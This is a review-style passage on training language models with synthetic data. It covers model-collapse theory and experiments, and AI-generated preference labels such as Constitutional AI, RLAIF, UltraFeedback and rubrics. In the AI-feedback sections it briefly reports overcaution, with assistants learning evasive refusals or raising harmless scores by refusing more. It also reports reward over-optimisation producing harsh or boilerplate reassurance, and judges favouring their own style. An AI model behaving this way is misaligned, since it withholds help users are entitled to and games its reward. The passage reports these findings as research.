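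The evidence from neural networks is more limited than the theory. With handwritten digits, Dohmatob and colleagues saw progress slow and then stop as the synthetic share rose. They also trained GPT-2 models on a mixture of TinyStories-like text and another GPT-2 model's imitations of it. Moderate shares of imitations slowed the improvement from more data, but they only predict an eventual plateau. When they trained on imitations alone, larger models did better than smaller ones up to about 30 billion tokens and worse beyond that.

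An earlier paper from the same group, *A Tale of Tails* (2024), described model collapse as a change in scaling laws, the rules that relate a model's loss to the amount of training data. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' summary, collapse occurs when synthetic text lacks the rare cases found in real text. A student model trained on that text cannot learn those cases, however many samples it draws. Enough real data can repair the problem, but no amount of purely synthetic data restores the original rate of improvement.

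These results are compatible with the benefits of accumulation, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error keeps growing with the number of rounds, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether it keeps falling as the dataset grows. In the regression example, it does neither. After 100 rounds of accumulation, the error is 1.63 times that of the first model. With 100 batches of real data, it would be roughly a hundredth of that first error. Accumulation keeps the error from growing, but the extra 99 batches don't improve the model.

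### What counts as collapse?

The disagreement is partly about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three are based on a rise in average loss on real data, which must be catastrophic, of any size, or without limit, depending on the definition. Four describe changes in the distribution: its variance shrinks to nothing, whole groups of cases disappear or merge, rare cases vanish, or the model produces things that never occur in real data. The eighth is a change in the scaling law.

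Under accumulation, the regression error rises by up to 64% from its starting value. Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. It does if any rise in error or a worse scaling law is enough, but not if the error must grow without limit.

Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on a mixture of real and accumulated synthetic faces. Its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They saw this as evidence that keeping real data only delays the decline, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse.

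A single paper can also shift between definitions. Shumailov and colleagues, as Schaeffer and colleagues note, define early collapse as the loss of rare cases but then prove that the expected error of a repeatedly refitted normal distribution grows without limit. That error grows because the mean drifts, which would happen even if the variance stayed the same. Whether it grows without limit depends on how the variance is estimated. The maximum likelihood estimate loses variance faster on average, so the mean moves in smaller steps, its average squared drift never exceeds the original variance σ², and the expected error stays limited.

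Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the average loss of future models is unlikely to explode, because developers keep their old data and filter new data. They expect some rare cases to disappear but can't say how many or how fast, and they leave open how scaling laws will change. Several of them also worked on the accumulation papers, so they are not neutral. Their criticism of the replacement experiments is still sound for pretraining on web text, but it is weaker for fine-tuning loops in which developers deliberately use fresh output in each round, as Sick and colleagues did with Gemma.

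### Adding fresh human data

Accumulation preserves the original data, but people also keep writing new text. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, studied a simple language model that estimates how often each token follows a given context. In every round it trains on n new tokens, of which an expected share α comes from people and the rest from the previous model. All earlier data are discarded. If R(t) is the expected squared error of its probabilities after round t, and R(0) is the error of the first model, trained on n human tokens, then

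R(t) = R(0) + (1 − 1/n)(1 − α)² R(t−1).

Like the formula in *Strong Model Collapse*, this has two parts, sampling error and a term that is roughly p²c². Here the synthetic share p is 1 − α, and c², the squared error of the synthetic data's source, is R(t−1). Unlike in that formula, the source changes each round, because each new generator has learned from fresh human text.

With a constant share α of human text and large n, the error settles at about R(0) / (α(2 − α)). That is 1.33 times the first model's error when half the text is human, and 5.3 times when a tenth is. With no human text, the error rises to n times the first model's, which equals the error of a model that only ever writes one token.

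Training only on the new human text, which is a tenth of the mixture's tokens, would give 10 times the first model's error, compared with 5.3 times for the whole mixture. The mixture does better because its synthetic text contains some of what earlier models learned from human text. Keeping the human text from every round would be better still, but this requires knowing which text people wrote.

If the dataset also grows, the error can go to zero. Any growth without limit is enough if the share of human text stays above some fixed minimum. The share can even decline if the dataset grows quickly enough. Bakshi and Chakraborty show that a share falling as 1/t is sufficient if the number of tokens grows as t². In their analysis, accumulating data without new human text never improves on the first model.

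They also consider a detector that removes some of the synthetic text before training, which raises the human share of what remains. But even the best possible detector becomes less accurate as the model's output becomes more like human text. The detector also selects text by origin rather than quality, unlike a verifier, which keeps correct answers whether a person or a model wrote them.

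## What degrades when language models are retrained on their own text?

The formulas in the previous section predict that errors build up when new data replace old, but not how those errors affect a model's writing. Most experiments on this effect have used small models.

### Small models and Wikipedia text

In the best-known experiment, published in *Nature* in 2024, Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly retrained OPT-125M, a Meta model with 125 million parameters. They started with WikiText-2, a small collection of highly rated Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on text generated by the previous one. Within ten rounds, the output contained repeated phrases.

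*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) uses a similar design. The model continues each 128-token passage for another 128 tokens, so a model that made no errors would reproduce the original data. It generates text by beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and, like a low sampling temperature, favours common wording.

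In *Collapse of Self-trained Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 deteriorated in much the same way. Prolonged training on its own output consistently ended in repetitive sequences, and the learning rate affected how soon this happened. Yanzhu Guo and colleagues, in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2024), found that variety in vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning declined over successive rounds.

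Predictable text seems to be part of the cause. *Learning by Surprise* (2024) sorted documents into ten groups by how easy they were to predict and tuned a separate copy of Llama-2-7B on each. The more predictable the documents, the more the tuned model concentrated its probability on a few next tokens. The effect also appeared with human-written documents, but it was stronger with AI-written ones.

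These experiments used little data and a narrow range of text. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) also used WikiText-2, for ten rounds with GPT-2 and a 360-million-parameter model. English encyclopedia articles are a poor sample of the text used to train commercial models.

### Repetition from reused random numbers

Some of the repetition in such experiments can come from the software that generates the text. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traced it to the seed, a number that determines the sequence of random numbers used in sampling.

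They used vLLM, a program for running language models. At each step, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. If one seed serves a whole batch of prompts, every prompt gets the same random numbers. Suppose a token has a probability p of 10% after many different prompts and its random number x is 0.05, which is unusually low. Its chance of winning, averaged over the other tokens' numbers, is

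e^(−x(1 − p)/p) = e^(−0.45) ≈ 64%.

The token will therefore appear at the same position in many unrelated texts, and training on them makes it more probable. If p rises to 30% and the next round reuses the seed, the chance of winning becomes 89%.

Liu and Han tested eight base models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each round, a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, a filter kept 2,100 of these continuations, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the base model on only those. They measured variety as the share of four-word sequences that were unique. For StableLM-2-1.6B, this share fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three rounds when every prompt in every round used the same random seed. It was still 0.96 when the prompts shared a new seed each round, and above 0.99 when each prompt had its own seed. Seven of the eight models lost most of their variety with the reused seed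 but kept it with separate seeds.

The damage from reusing a seed also persisted. After three rounds of reuse, Liu and Han gave each prompt its own seed, but one favoured phrase still appeared in 46% of StableLM's texts.

Even with separate seeds, five models drifted slowly and three became incoherent. By the third round, 93% of the texts from Granite-3.3-2B, an IBM model, contained long runs of symbols. Nearly all of its four-word sequences were still unique, so the measure of variety did not detect the failure.

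This finding casts some doubt on one result from the previous section. Kazdan and colleagues' code for tuning Gemma 2 sent 64 identical empty prompts at a time with a shared seed. In their released data for one round of the 27-billion-parameter model, three quarters of the rows are texts that occur 54 to 60 times. Duplicates may explain part of the collapse that Kazdan and colleagues saw under replacement, but Liu and Han did not measure how much, and they audited no other published pipeline. Reused seeds can't explain repetition in experiments that generate text by beam search, which makes no random draws.

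### The OLMo-2 experiments

*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tests whether more capable models also deteriorate. It uses OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, whose pretraining data is public, so the study could measure how well each retrained model still predicted its original training text.

Their measure was perplexity, a standard way of expressing prediction error. For a text of N tokens to which the model gives probabilities p₁, …, p_N, it is

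perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ).

If a model assigns two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity on them is 4, as if each token were one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss in the previous section, so the two rise and fall together.

In each of three rounds, the model generated a billion tokens, starting from an empty prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a passage in the original corpus. The researchers then continued pretraining the same model on this text, adding no human text apart from the short openings. The scores below are averages over six benchmarks of knowledge, reading and reasoning.

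| Model | Opening | Score at start | Score after 3 rounds | Perplexity at start | Perplexity after 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | None | 59.9 | 58.6 | 11.04 | 11.84 |
| 7 billion | 3 tokens | 59.9 | 58.4 | 11.04 | 11.99 |
| 7 billion | 64 tokens | 59.9 | 59.0 | 11.04 | 12.01 |
| 13 billion | None | 65.3 | 63.6 | 9.61 | 10.24 |
| 13 billion | 3 tokens | 65.3 | 63.1 | 9.61 | 10.07 |
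| 13 billion | 64 tokens | 65.3 | 63.6 | 9.61 | 10.12 |

No setting raised the average score in any round. Perplexity improved only once, when the larger model's fell to 9.32 after one round with an empty prompt. By the second round it had risen above its starting value. The improvement is doubtful, because another table in the paper shows perplexity rising slightly for the same comparison, from 10.50 to 10.60.

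Filtering did not help much either. For one round with the smaller model, Nakamura and colleagues generated three times as much text and kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity, as measured by the model. Keeping the middle third brought the average score back to its starting value of 59.9, but every filter made perplexity on the original corpus worse than using no filter.

They also looked for the cause. The texts became somewhat more alike over the rounds, but this did not consistently match the loss in scores. With 64-token openings, the smaller model's texts ended up the least varied, yet its score fell the least. The decline in quality was clearer. When the prompt was empty, GPT-4o preferred the smaller model's text to the original corpus in 11% of comparisons in the first round and 1% in the third.

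To rule out a fault in the training setup, the researchers trained the models on a billion tokens from the next stage of OLMo-2's own training data. The smaller model's average rose to 60.6, but the larger model's stayed at 65.3. The larger model's average fell to 65.1 after more training on its original corpus and to 64.5 after training on generated text, so part of its small decline may come from further training itself. The declines after three rounds are more convincing because they occurred in all six settings.

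### Do human-designed pipelines explain the successes?

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that self-improvement has probably succeeded elsewhere because of human-designed pipelines that "inject external intelligence". Their experiments can't establish this, because they tested only self-training without such a pipeline, which failed.

Results from earlier sections support part of the conclusion. With an empty prompt, OLMo-2 trains on samples from its own distribution, so in theory it has nothing to gain. But in Self-Instruct and the Gemma experiments, people gave the teacher worked examples or a stored solution that the student did not see.

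However, "external intelligence" overstates what people contributed. Gemma gained five points on MMLU from its own unfiltered questions, even though people supplied little more than a list of topics. Researchers could test this directly by running such a pipeline on OLMo-2 and removing the seed examples, the topics and the filter one at a time.

The experiments also provide little evidence about mixing generated text with human text. In the pretraining studies described earlier, mixtures often outperformed human text alone, and the generated part usually consisted of rewritten human pages. OLMo-2, by contrast, started from at most 64 tokens of human text, and its output was used for training without any human text.

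### Code and simple filters

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) tested whether simple filters could prevent the decline in code models, since programs are easier to check than prose. Four models were retrained for five rounds, each time on 5,000 generated samples. Two kinds of filter used fixed rules, either keeping only code that Python could compile or removing short or repetitive samples. Two further filters relied on the model itself. One kept the quarter of samples that were most predictable to the model, and the other kept the quarter it rated most highly as "good".

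The table shows the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. It gives the better result for each kind of filter.

| Model | Start | No filter | Fixed rule | Model's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1 billion | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2, 3 billion | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
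| Code Llama, 7 billion | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model ended far below its starting score. The results don't establish Song and colleagues' conclusion that stable retraining needs checks from outside the model. Filtering by the model's own score worked best for three of the four models here. On MBPP+, another set of programming problems, two models did best with no filter.

The fixed rules were also weak checks. In the fifth round with Qwen2.5-Coder, the compiler filter raised the share of valid programs in the training data from 33% to 90%, but a valid program can still solve the wrong problem, and none of the main filters tested for that. In a further experiment, replacing 5% of the filtered samples with fresh verified data did not help. The model kept 18% of its starting score, compared with 25% with the filter alone and 36% with neither. These comparisons are weak evidence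 about what happens when developers test solutions, and training for 3,000 steps on each small dataset may have caused some of the damage.

### Which forms of language disappear first?

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied the order in which features of language disappear. They started from research on iterated learning, in which each person learns a small language from the previous learner's output. Over successive learners, regular forms tend to replace irregular ones.

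The experiment trained Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten rounds, with 50,000 passages per round and five random seeds per condition. The first round used human text, and each later round used only the previous model's output. Every round started from the base model, so changes could carry over only through the training text.

When Llama-2 was retrained on its own text, the rarest quarter of 50 sentence constructions kept 32% of its original entropy, a measure of variety, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions and "It was Tom who called", lasted 4.2 rounds on average, compared with 6.1 for passives and comparatives and 8.7 for basic sentence patterns. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that models lose the practical use of language before its grammar. But common constructions also lasted longer, so frequency may explain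 much of this order.

Irregular verbs followed the same pattern. Forms like "wringed" replaced "wrung" by the third round, while "went" mostly survived all ten.

The match between similarity in meaning and similarity in sentence structure rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three rounds of retraining, then fell to 0.31. Scores on a separate test of generalising to new sentences rose from 34% to 39%, then fell to 21%. A developer who stopped after three rounds could mistake the early gains for lasting improvement. Keeping only the best 70% of passages, as judged by a larger Llama model, held the first measure at 0.48, while keeping a random 70% made almost no difference.

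Their evidence of a narrower vocabulary is less convincing. They fitted word frequencies to a curve in which the frequency of the word of rank r is proportional to r^(−α), and α fell from 1.07 to 0.82. A lower α means that frequency falls more slowly from common words to rare ones, which does not by itself show that rare words disappeared.

### Social bias

Repeated training can also strengthen associations that were already in the data. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on 27,752 human biographies from 28 professions, then trained it for five rounds on biographies it had written. In the main version of the experiment, each generated biography began with 30 tokens from a human one, so nearly half the training text was still human.

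The main measure takes the difference between how often the model correctly identifies each profession for men and for women, squares it, and averages the results across professions. After one round, this gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8, while MMLU accuracy barely changed, from 42.1% to 42.0%. After five rounds, the gap was 19.4 and accuracy was 32.1%. The model had become better at recognising female nurses relative to male nurses, and male professors relative to female professors.

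Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias appears before general decline. Their evidence comes mainly from the first round, since MMLU accuracy had already fallen to 39.5% after the second. The initial tuning on human biographies had also widened the gap, from 10.3 to 13.2, so narrow training alone can produce a change of this size. When the model wrote biographies from three human examples instead, the gap rose to 18.8 in two rounds but was back to 13.5 after five, by which point MMLU accuracy had fallen to about the level of guessing.

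### Can developers detect the damage early?

Variety plausibly declines first, then recall of rare facts, then calibration, and finally accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The experiments support only parts of this order.

In the study by Guo and colleagues, rare constructions and irregular forms clearly disappeared before common ones. The evidence about rare facts is weaker. In the smaller OLMo-2 model with an empty prompt, accuracy on the factual test Natural Questions fell from 29.0% to 26.0%, while the MMLU score fell by only 0.4 points. In the larger model, both scores fell by 1.5 points. Granite's incoherent text shows that output can fail badly without its wording becoming less varied.

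The claim that calibration declines before accuracy comes from Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*. They trained Pythia-6.9B on mathematics problems, 30% generated and 70% human. After one round, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.14, while accuracy barely changed, from 24.1% to 23.8%, before falling to 21.3% and 18.9% in the next two rounds. But another table in the same paper gives 19.3% for accuracy after the first round. If that figure is right, accuracy fell by a fifth in the same round that calibration worsened. Calibration is worth tracking, but this study is too inconsistent to show that it declines first.

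Perplexity on a fixed set of human text is a more dependable check than perplexity on the latest training data. In the biography experiment, perplexity on the latest training data fell from 16.1 to 10.6 over five rounds because the generated text had become easier to predict, while MMLU accuracy dropped by ten points.

A model's approval of its own work can mislead in the same way. In one code experiment by Song and colleagues, acceptance scores rose while the programs became less correct. Developers can catch both repetition and incoherence by counting how many outputs share a phrase and using a separate, unchanged model to measure how predictable the outputs are. Closed-book questions about obscure facts and comparisons between social groups would detect losses that both measures miss.

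## Can AI judgments replace human preference labels?

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced some of the human labels in preference training with a language model's judgments. They kept human labels for helpfulness but used none for harm. To train the assistant to avoid harmful answers, they had the model judge answers against a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution.

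### Constitutional AI

The method has a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage. The supervised stage starts from an assistant that Anthropic had trained to be helpful, using human judgments, but had not trained to avoid harm.

1. The assistant answers a prompt that someone designed to draw out a harmful answer.
2. It criticises its answer according to one of 16 principles, drawn at random.
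3. It rewrites the answer to fix the problems it found.
4. It repeats the criticism and the rewriting with newly drawn principles, for four revisions in all.

In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends a (fictitious) app. The assistant is then asked to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in that answer. It replies that breaking into the network invades the neighbour's privacy and may be against the law. When told to remove such content, it writes a new answer that advises against the idea and warns of legal trouble. The training example contains only the user's question and the new answer. As in SELF-ALIGN, the model learns to do by default what it first did only with extra prompting.

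Anthropic ran this on 182,831 prompts, about three quarters of them written by a model. It then fine-tuned a base model on all the revisions, together with the original assistant's answers to ordinary requests so that the new model would stay helpful. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. The criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and the largest models did almost as well when they revised their answers without writing a criticism first.

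In the reinforcement learning stage, the tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A judge model, normally a base model, receives the conversation, a randomly chosen principle and the two answers as options A and B. Its probabilities for "A" and "B" become the label. Anthropic trained a single reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then used that model to train the assistant further.

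Crowdworkers found the assistant trained on AI labels for harm less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both harm and helpfulness. But the comparison was biased towards the AI labels. When Anthropic collected its human labels for harm, workers had tended to reward evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". For the new tests, it told workers to prefer answers that explain the objection. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the assistant trained only on human labels had therefore probably learned to give evasive answers, which workers marked down in the new tests.

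Too much training against the reward model also made the assistant treat users harshly or add reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts.

People still wrote the principles, the worked examples in the judge's prompt and 42,496 of the harmful prompts. They also provided all the helpfulness labels and carried out the final tests. Bai and colleagues chose the principles ad hoc for research and thought a wider group should revise them.

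### How a judge model produces a label

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google compared human and AI labels on the same task under the same conditions, which Constitutional AI had not done. The abbreviations stand for reinforcement learning from AI feedback and from human feedback. All the models came from Google's PaLM 2 family, with the smallest version as the student and usually the largest as the judge.

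One task was to summarise posts from the website Reddit. The judge's prompt describes a good summary in terms of coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, then gives the post and two summaries. The judge first writes out its reasons. The program adds these to the prompt, followed by "Preferred Summary=", and reads the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. If these are p₁ and p₂, the preference for the summary in first place is

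p₁ / (p₁ + p₂).

Suppose summary A comes first and "1" has a probability of 0.72 and "2" has 0.18, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. The preference for A is then 0.72/0.90 = 0.80. The program also runs the prompt with the summaries in the opposite order. If "1" then has a probability of 0.54 and "2" has 0.36, the preference for A is 0.36/0.90 = 0.40. The final label is the average, 0.60. The judge gave the first summary a higher probability in both orders, but by a wider margin when that summary was A.

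A label of 0.60 is called a soft label, as opposed to a hard label of 0 or 1. Let y be the label for A, Δ the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, and σ(Δ) the Bradley-Terry probability that A is preferred. Training minimises

−y log σ(Δ) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(Δ)).

For y = 0.60, the loss is lowest when σ(Δ) is also 0.60, at a score difference Δ of ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. With a hard label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so a narrow verdict pushes the scores as far apart as a clear one. Anthropic had the same problem when its judge reasoned before answering, because the judge's probabilities were then almost always close to 0 or 1. Limiting the labels to between 0.40 and 0.60 made the assistant's answers less extreme. With those limits, the loss for any single comparison is lowest at a score difference of no more than about 0.41.

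Lee and colleagues measured how often the judge agreed with human labels. Asking the judge for reasons raised agreement on summaries only slightly, from 77.4% to 78.0%. Some techniques that often help elsewhere lowered it. Agreement fell to 69.8% when the prompt contained eight worked examples but no request for reasons, and to 72.8% when the program averaged the verdicts from 16 randomly sampled lines of reasoning. The judge's size mattered much more. The medium-sized judge agreed with people 73.8% of the time and the smallest 62.7%.

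Lee and colleagues' AI judge agreed with human raters 78% of the time, while human raters agree with each other on about 73% to 77% of these summaries. This comparison probably favors the judge, because they tested it only on pairs where the human rater had been confident, which are likely easier than average.

### AI and human labels compared

The researchers used each kind of label to train a reward model and then a student. The table shows how often human evaluators preferred the student's answers to those of a baseline, the same model before reinforcement learning. For harmless dialogue, it shows how often they marked the student's answers as harmless rather than harmful. Figures in brackets are estimates with the effect of answer length removed.

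| Training signal | Summaries, preferred | Helpful dialogue, preferred | Harmless dialogue, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) | 76% (78%) |
| AI labels, largest judge | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) | 88% (91%) |
| AI labels, judge the same size as the student | 68% (59%) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Direct scores, judge the same size as the student | 74% (65%) | 66% | Not tested |
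| Baseline | – | – | 64% (64%) |

In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred the model trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% of the time for helpful dialogue. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split.

AI labels did better than human labels only for harmless dialogue. Noise in the human labels may be part of the reason, since a reward model trained on them predicted held-out human labels only 72.1% of the time, the lowest figure for the three tasks. A model can also easily raise its harmless rate by refusing more requests, because the measure does not penalize unhelpfulness.

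Length explains a good part of the improvement in summaries. The baseline's summaries averaged 132 characters, compared with 161 after training on human labels and 164 after training on AI labels. Lee and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the evaluators' choice from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate the win rates at equal length. Both win rates fell by 12 points, so people had rewarded length about as much as the AI judge had.

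The AI labels were much cheaper. Lee and colleagues estimated that each AI comparison cost $0.06 at GPT-4's 2023 prices, including the second query with the order reversed, compared with $0.67 for a human label. By 2026, according to Lambert's figures, human labels cost at least 100 times as much as AI labels.

Adding AI labels to human ones brought no further gain. In summarization, a student trained on both won 71% of comparisons with the baseline, and one trained only on human labels won 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues tried only one way of combining the two kinds of label. They suggest starting with AI labels and then collecting human labels on the improved model's answers, or using far more AI labels than human ones.

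A reward model's agreement with human labels poorly predicted the quality of the language model trained with it. For summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels matched held-out human labels 74.2% of the time, and the one trained on human labels matched them 79.3% of the time, yet the language models trained with them did equally well. When the researchers gave the AI judge a simpler prompt, the reward model's agreement rose to 77.9%, but human evaluators preferred the language model trained using the detailed prompt in 59% of comparisons.

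### Judges no stronger than the student

With the largest judge, the student learns from a much stronger model, so its gains could come from distillation. Using a judge the same size as the student removes most of that advantage, and evaluators still preferred the resulting student to the baseline 68% of the time.

This is surprising for a judge that agreed with people in only 62.7% of cases. The judge was also very sensitive to order. When shown each pair in both orders, it chose the same position both times for 56% of pairs, almost always the second. But averaging the results from the two orders pulls the label for such a pair towards 0.50, so the pair has little effect on training. The reward model is also fitted to many thousands of labels, which lets scattered errors partly cancel. It matched held-out human labels 66.4% of the time, more often than the judge did on its own test, although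 the two tests used different examples.

Lee and colleagues then dropped the reward model. In their direct method, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 during the student's training. The final score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, so a judge split equally between 7 and 8 gives 7.5. This avoids a problem with reward models, which learn from the student's early answers and become less reliable as the student's style changes. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those produced with a reward model trained on a same-size judge's labels in 60% of comparisons.

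For helpful dialogue, the judge was an exact copy of the student before training, and evaluators preferred the trained student to that starting model 66% of the time. Because the model both wrote and scored all the answers, this is a clear case of improvement through a model's own judgment. However, the model had already been instruction-tuned, and the judge's prompt specified what to look for. Lee and colleagues did not go on to repeated self-judging, in which the improved student becomes the next judge.

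### Noise and bias

Lambert describes human labels as noisy but not very biased, and AI labels as the reverse. The difference matters because collecting more labels can average out noise but not a shared bias. If eleven people each have a 70% chance of picking the better answer and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 92% of the time. Asking the same model eleven times at temperature 0 returns the same verdict each time. If the model favors longer answers regardless of content, training on more of its labels strengthens that bias in the student.

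Bias towards the response in a particular position is the easiest to measure and reduce. When each pair was shown in both orders, the largest PaLM 2 judge chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and in 94% of those cases it chose the first. The smaller judges favoured the second position, so a correction made for one judge may not suit another. Showing each pair in both orders reduces the bias for any of them, but doubles the number of queries.

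Developers can't remove a judge's preference for certain content and styles by swapping the order of the answers. Lambert cites evidence that models rate their own answers above those of other models. A student model trained on such a judge's labels will move towards the judge's style, whether or not users like it.

*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared asking judges to rate each answer separately with asking them which of two answers is better. For both human and AI judges, the ratings conflicted with the direct choice in 60% of comparisons. Some of the disagreement between human and AI labels may therefore come from how researchers ask for them.

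### Why not train on the judge's own answers?

A judge that is much stronger than the student could write the training answers itself instead of judging answers. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) compared these two uses in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They trained base models from several families, including Llama, Mistral and Yi, using requests from ShareGPT, a public collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT.

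One version of each model trained in the usual two steps, first on GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of the requests, then on GPT-4's preferences between answers to the rest. Another version trained only on GPT-4's answers to all the requests. The researchers measured how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answers to those of text-davinci-003, Alpaca's teacher.

Training on GPT-4's preferences clearly improved most of the models first tuned on GPT-3.5's answers, some by more than ten percentage points. But tuning on GPT-4's answers alone did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, the preferences added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Claude supplied both. Sharma and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from using a weak model to write the answers and a strong one to supply the preferences.

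They illustrate a possible cause with a simulation of 100 answers ranked by quality. The student's answers are around the 40th percentile and the teacher's around the 80th. Comparing two of the student's answers shows which is better, but if neither is good, the student has no good example to learn from. Imitating the teacher gives higher average quality than learning from these comparisons, even though the teacher is imperfect. Feedback could do better if the student sometimes wrote answers above the teacher's usual level.

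The base model also limited how much feedback could help. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of comparisons after training on preferences between its own answers, and 68.5% after training on preferences between Llama 7B's. Llama won 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's. Even with better answers to compare, Llama did not become as good as Mistral, which fits the view that tuning mostly draws on abilities a model already has.

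The experiment favoured AI feedback in one respect, because GPT-4 was the judge in both training and testing. But if GPT-4 gives higher ratings to its own style, the test also favoured student models that had copied its answers. Win rates on one set of chat requests are weak evidence of reasoning ability or factual accuracy.

The objection is strong for developers who have access to a better model and are allowed to use its answers, but much weaker when the judge is no better than the student. In theory, a model gains nothing from copying its own unselected answers, but Lee and colleagues' student did improve from its own scores. Sharma and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to human feedback. People often find it easier to compare two detailed answers than to write one, while a model may need more compute to judge than to write because it has to read both answers.

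### One model's taste in a shared dataset

A research group can reuse someone else's AI labels, which spreads one judge's preferences across many models. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used set of such labels, built on 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. Four models answered each instruction, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from small open models to GPT-4. GPT-4 then received all four answers together, with written descriptions of each score. It scored every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave its reasons.

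This design reduces some known faults. The pool includes weak and strong models from the same family, so a reward model is less likely to reward a family's style instead of quality. Separate scores make it less likely that one impressive feature determines the whole rating. But GPT-4 scored every answer, including its own.

Much of the detail in the scores is lost before training. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025), a standard version of the dataset labels the answer with the highest overall score as better and a random one of the other three as worse. If the four scores are 4.8, 4.7, 3 and 2, the two answers could differ by as little as 0.1 or as much as 2.8, but the hard label would be the same.

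Cui and colleagues tested how well GPT-4's judgments matched people's. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained only on UltraFeedback predicted human choices 66.8% of the time on average across four human-labelled datasets. Adding human labels from three of these datasets to the training data raised the average to 71.0%. On the fourth dataset, which was not used for training, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%. The human labels evidently taught the reward model more about the preferences of particular groups of raters than about people's preferences in general.

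The effect on students is also uneven. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that training a model on the original UltraFeedback pairs produced the largest gain on AlpacaEval 2, where the grader, a GPT-4 model, was the most closely related to the judge. The model's win rate there rose from 8.3% to 15.5%. Its score on GSM8K rose from 75.8% to 79.5%, while its score on IFEval, which a program grades, went from 71.3% to 71.2%.

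### Rubrics

A preference label records only which of two answers is better, so the preferred answer can still be wrong. A rubric lists criteria for one prompt, and a judge model checks an answer against each criterion. Lambert dates the rise of rubrics in training to late 2024 and 2025, when developers wanted to extend reinforcement learning to questions without an answer key.

One of his examples asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, each from a different culture and period. Its rubric has five firm requirements, such as giving exactly five artefacts and describing the history of each, and five broader principles, such as clarity. Other rubrics give each item a weight and subtract points for common mistakes.

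For the egg question from the opening section, a rubric might give 5 points for a time between five and seven minutes, 3 for saying the water should already be boiling, and 2 for mentioning the size of the egg. It might also subtract 1 for padding. A long-winded answer that says "six minutes in boiling water" would get 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 out of 10. The twelve-minute answer would not get the 5 points, even if it compared well with a worse answer.

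Someone still has to know that six minutes is right. Models usually write the rubrics, since each prompt needs its own, and any error in a rubric becomes part of the reward. For this reason, one prompt that Lambert reprints, for science questions, gives the model a reference answer. A rubric becomes more like an outside check as its items get closer to facts from such a source or to things a program can count. Items such as "engaging language" still depend on the judge's taste. Lambert considers the benefits of rubric rewards established for skills such as scientific reasoning and factuality.

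### Where people still label

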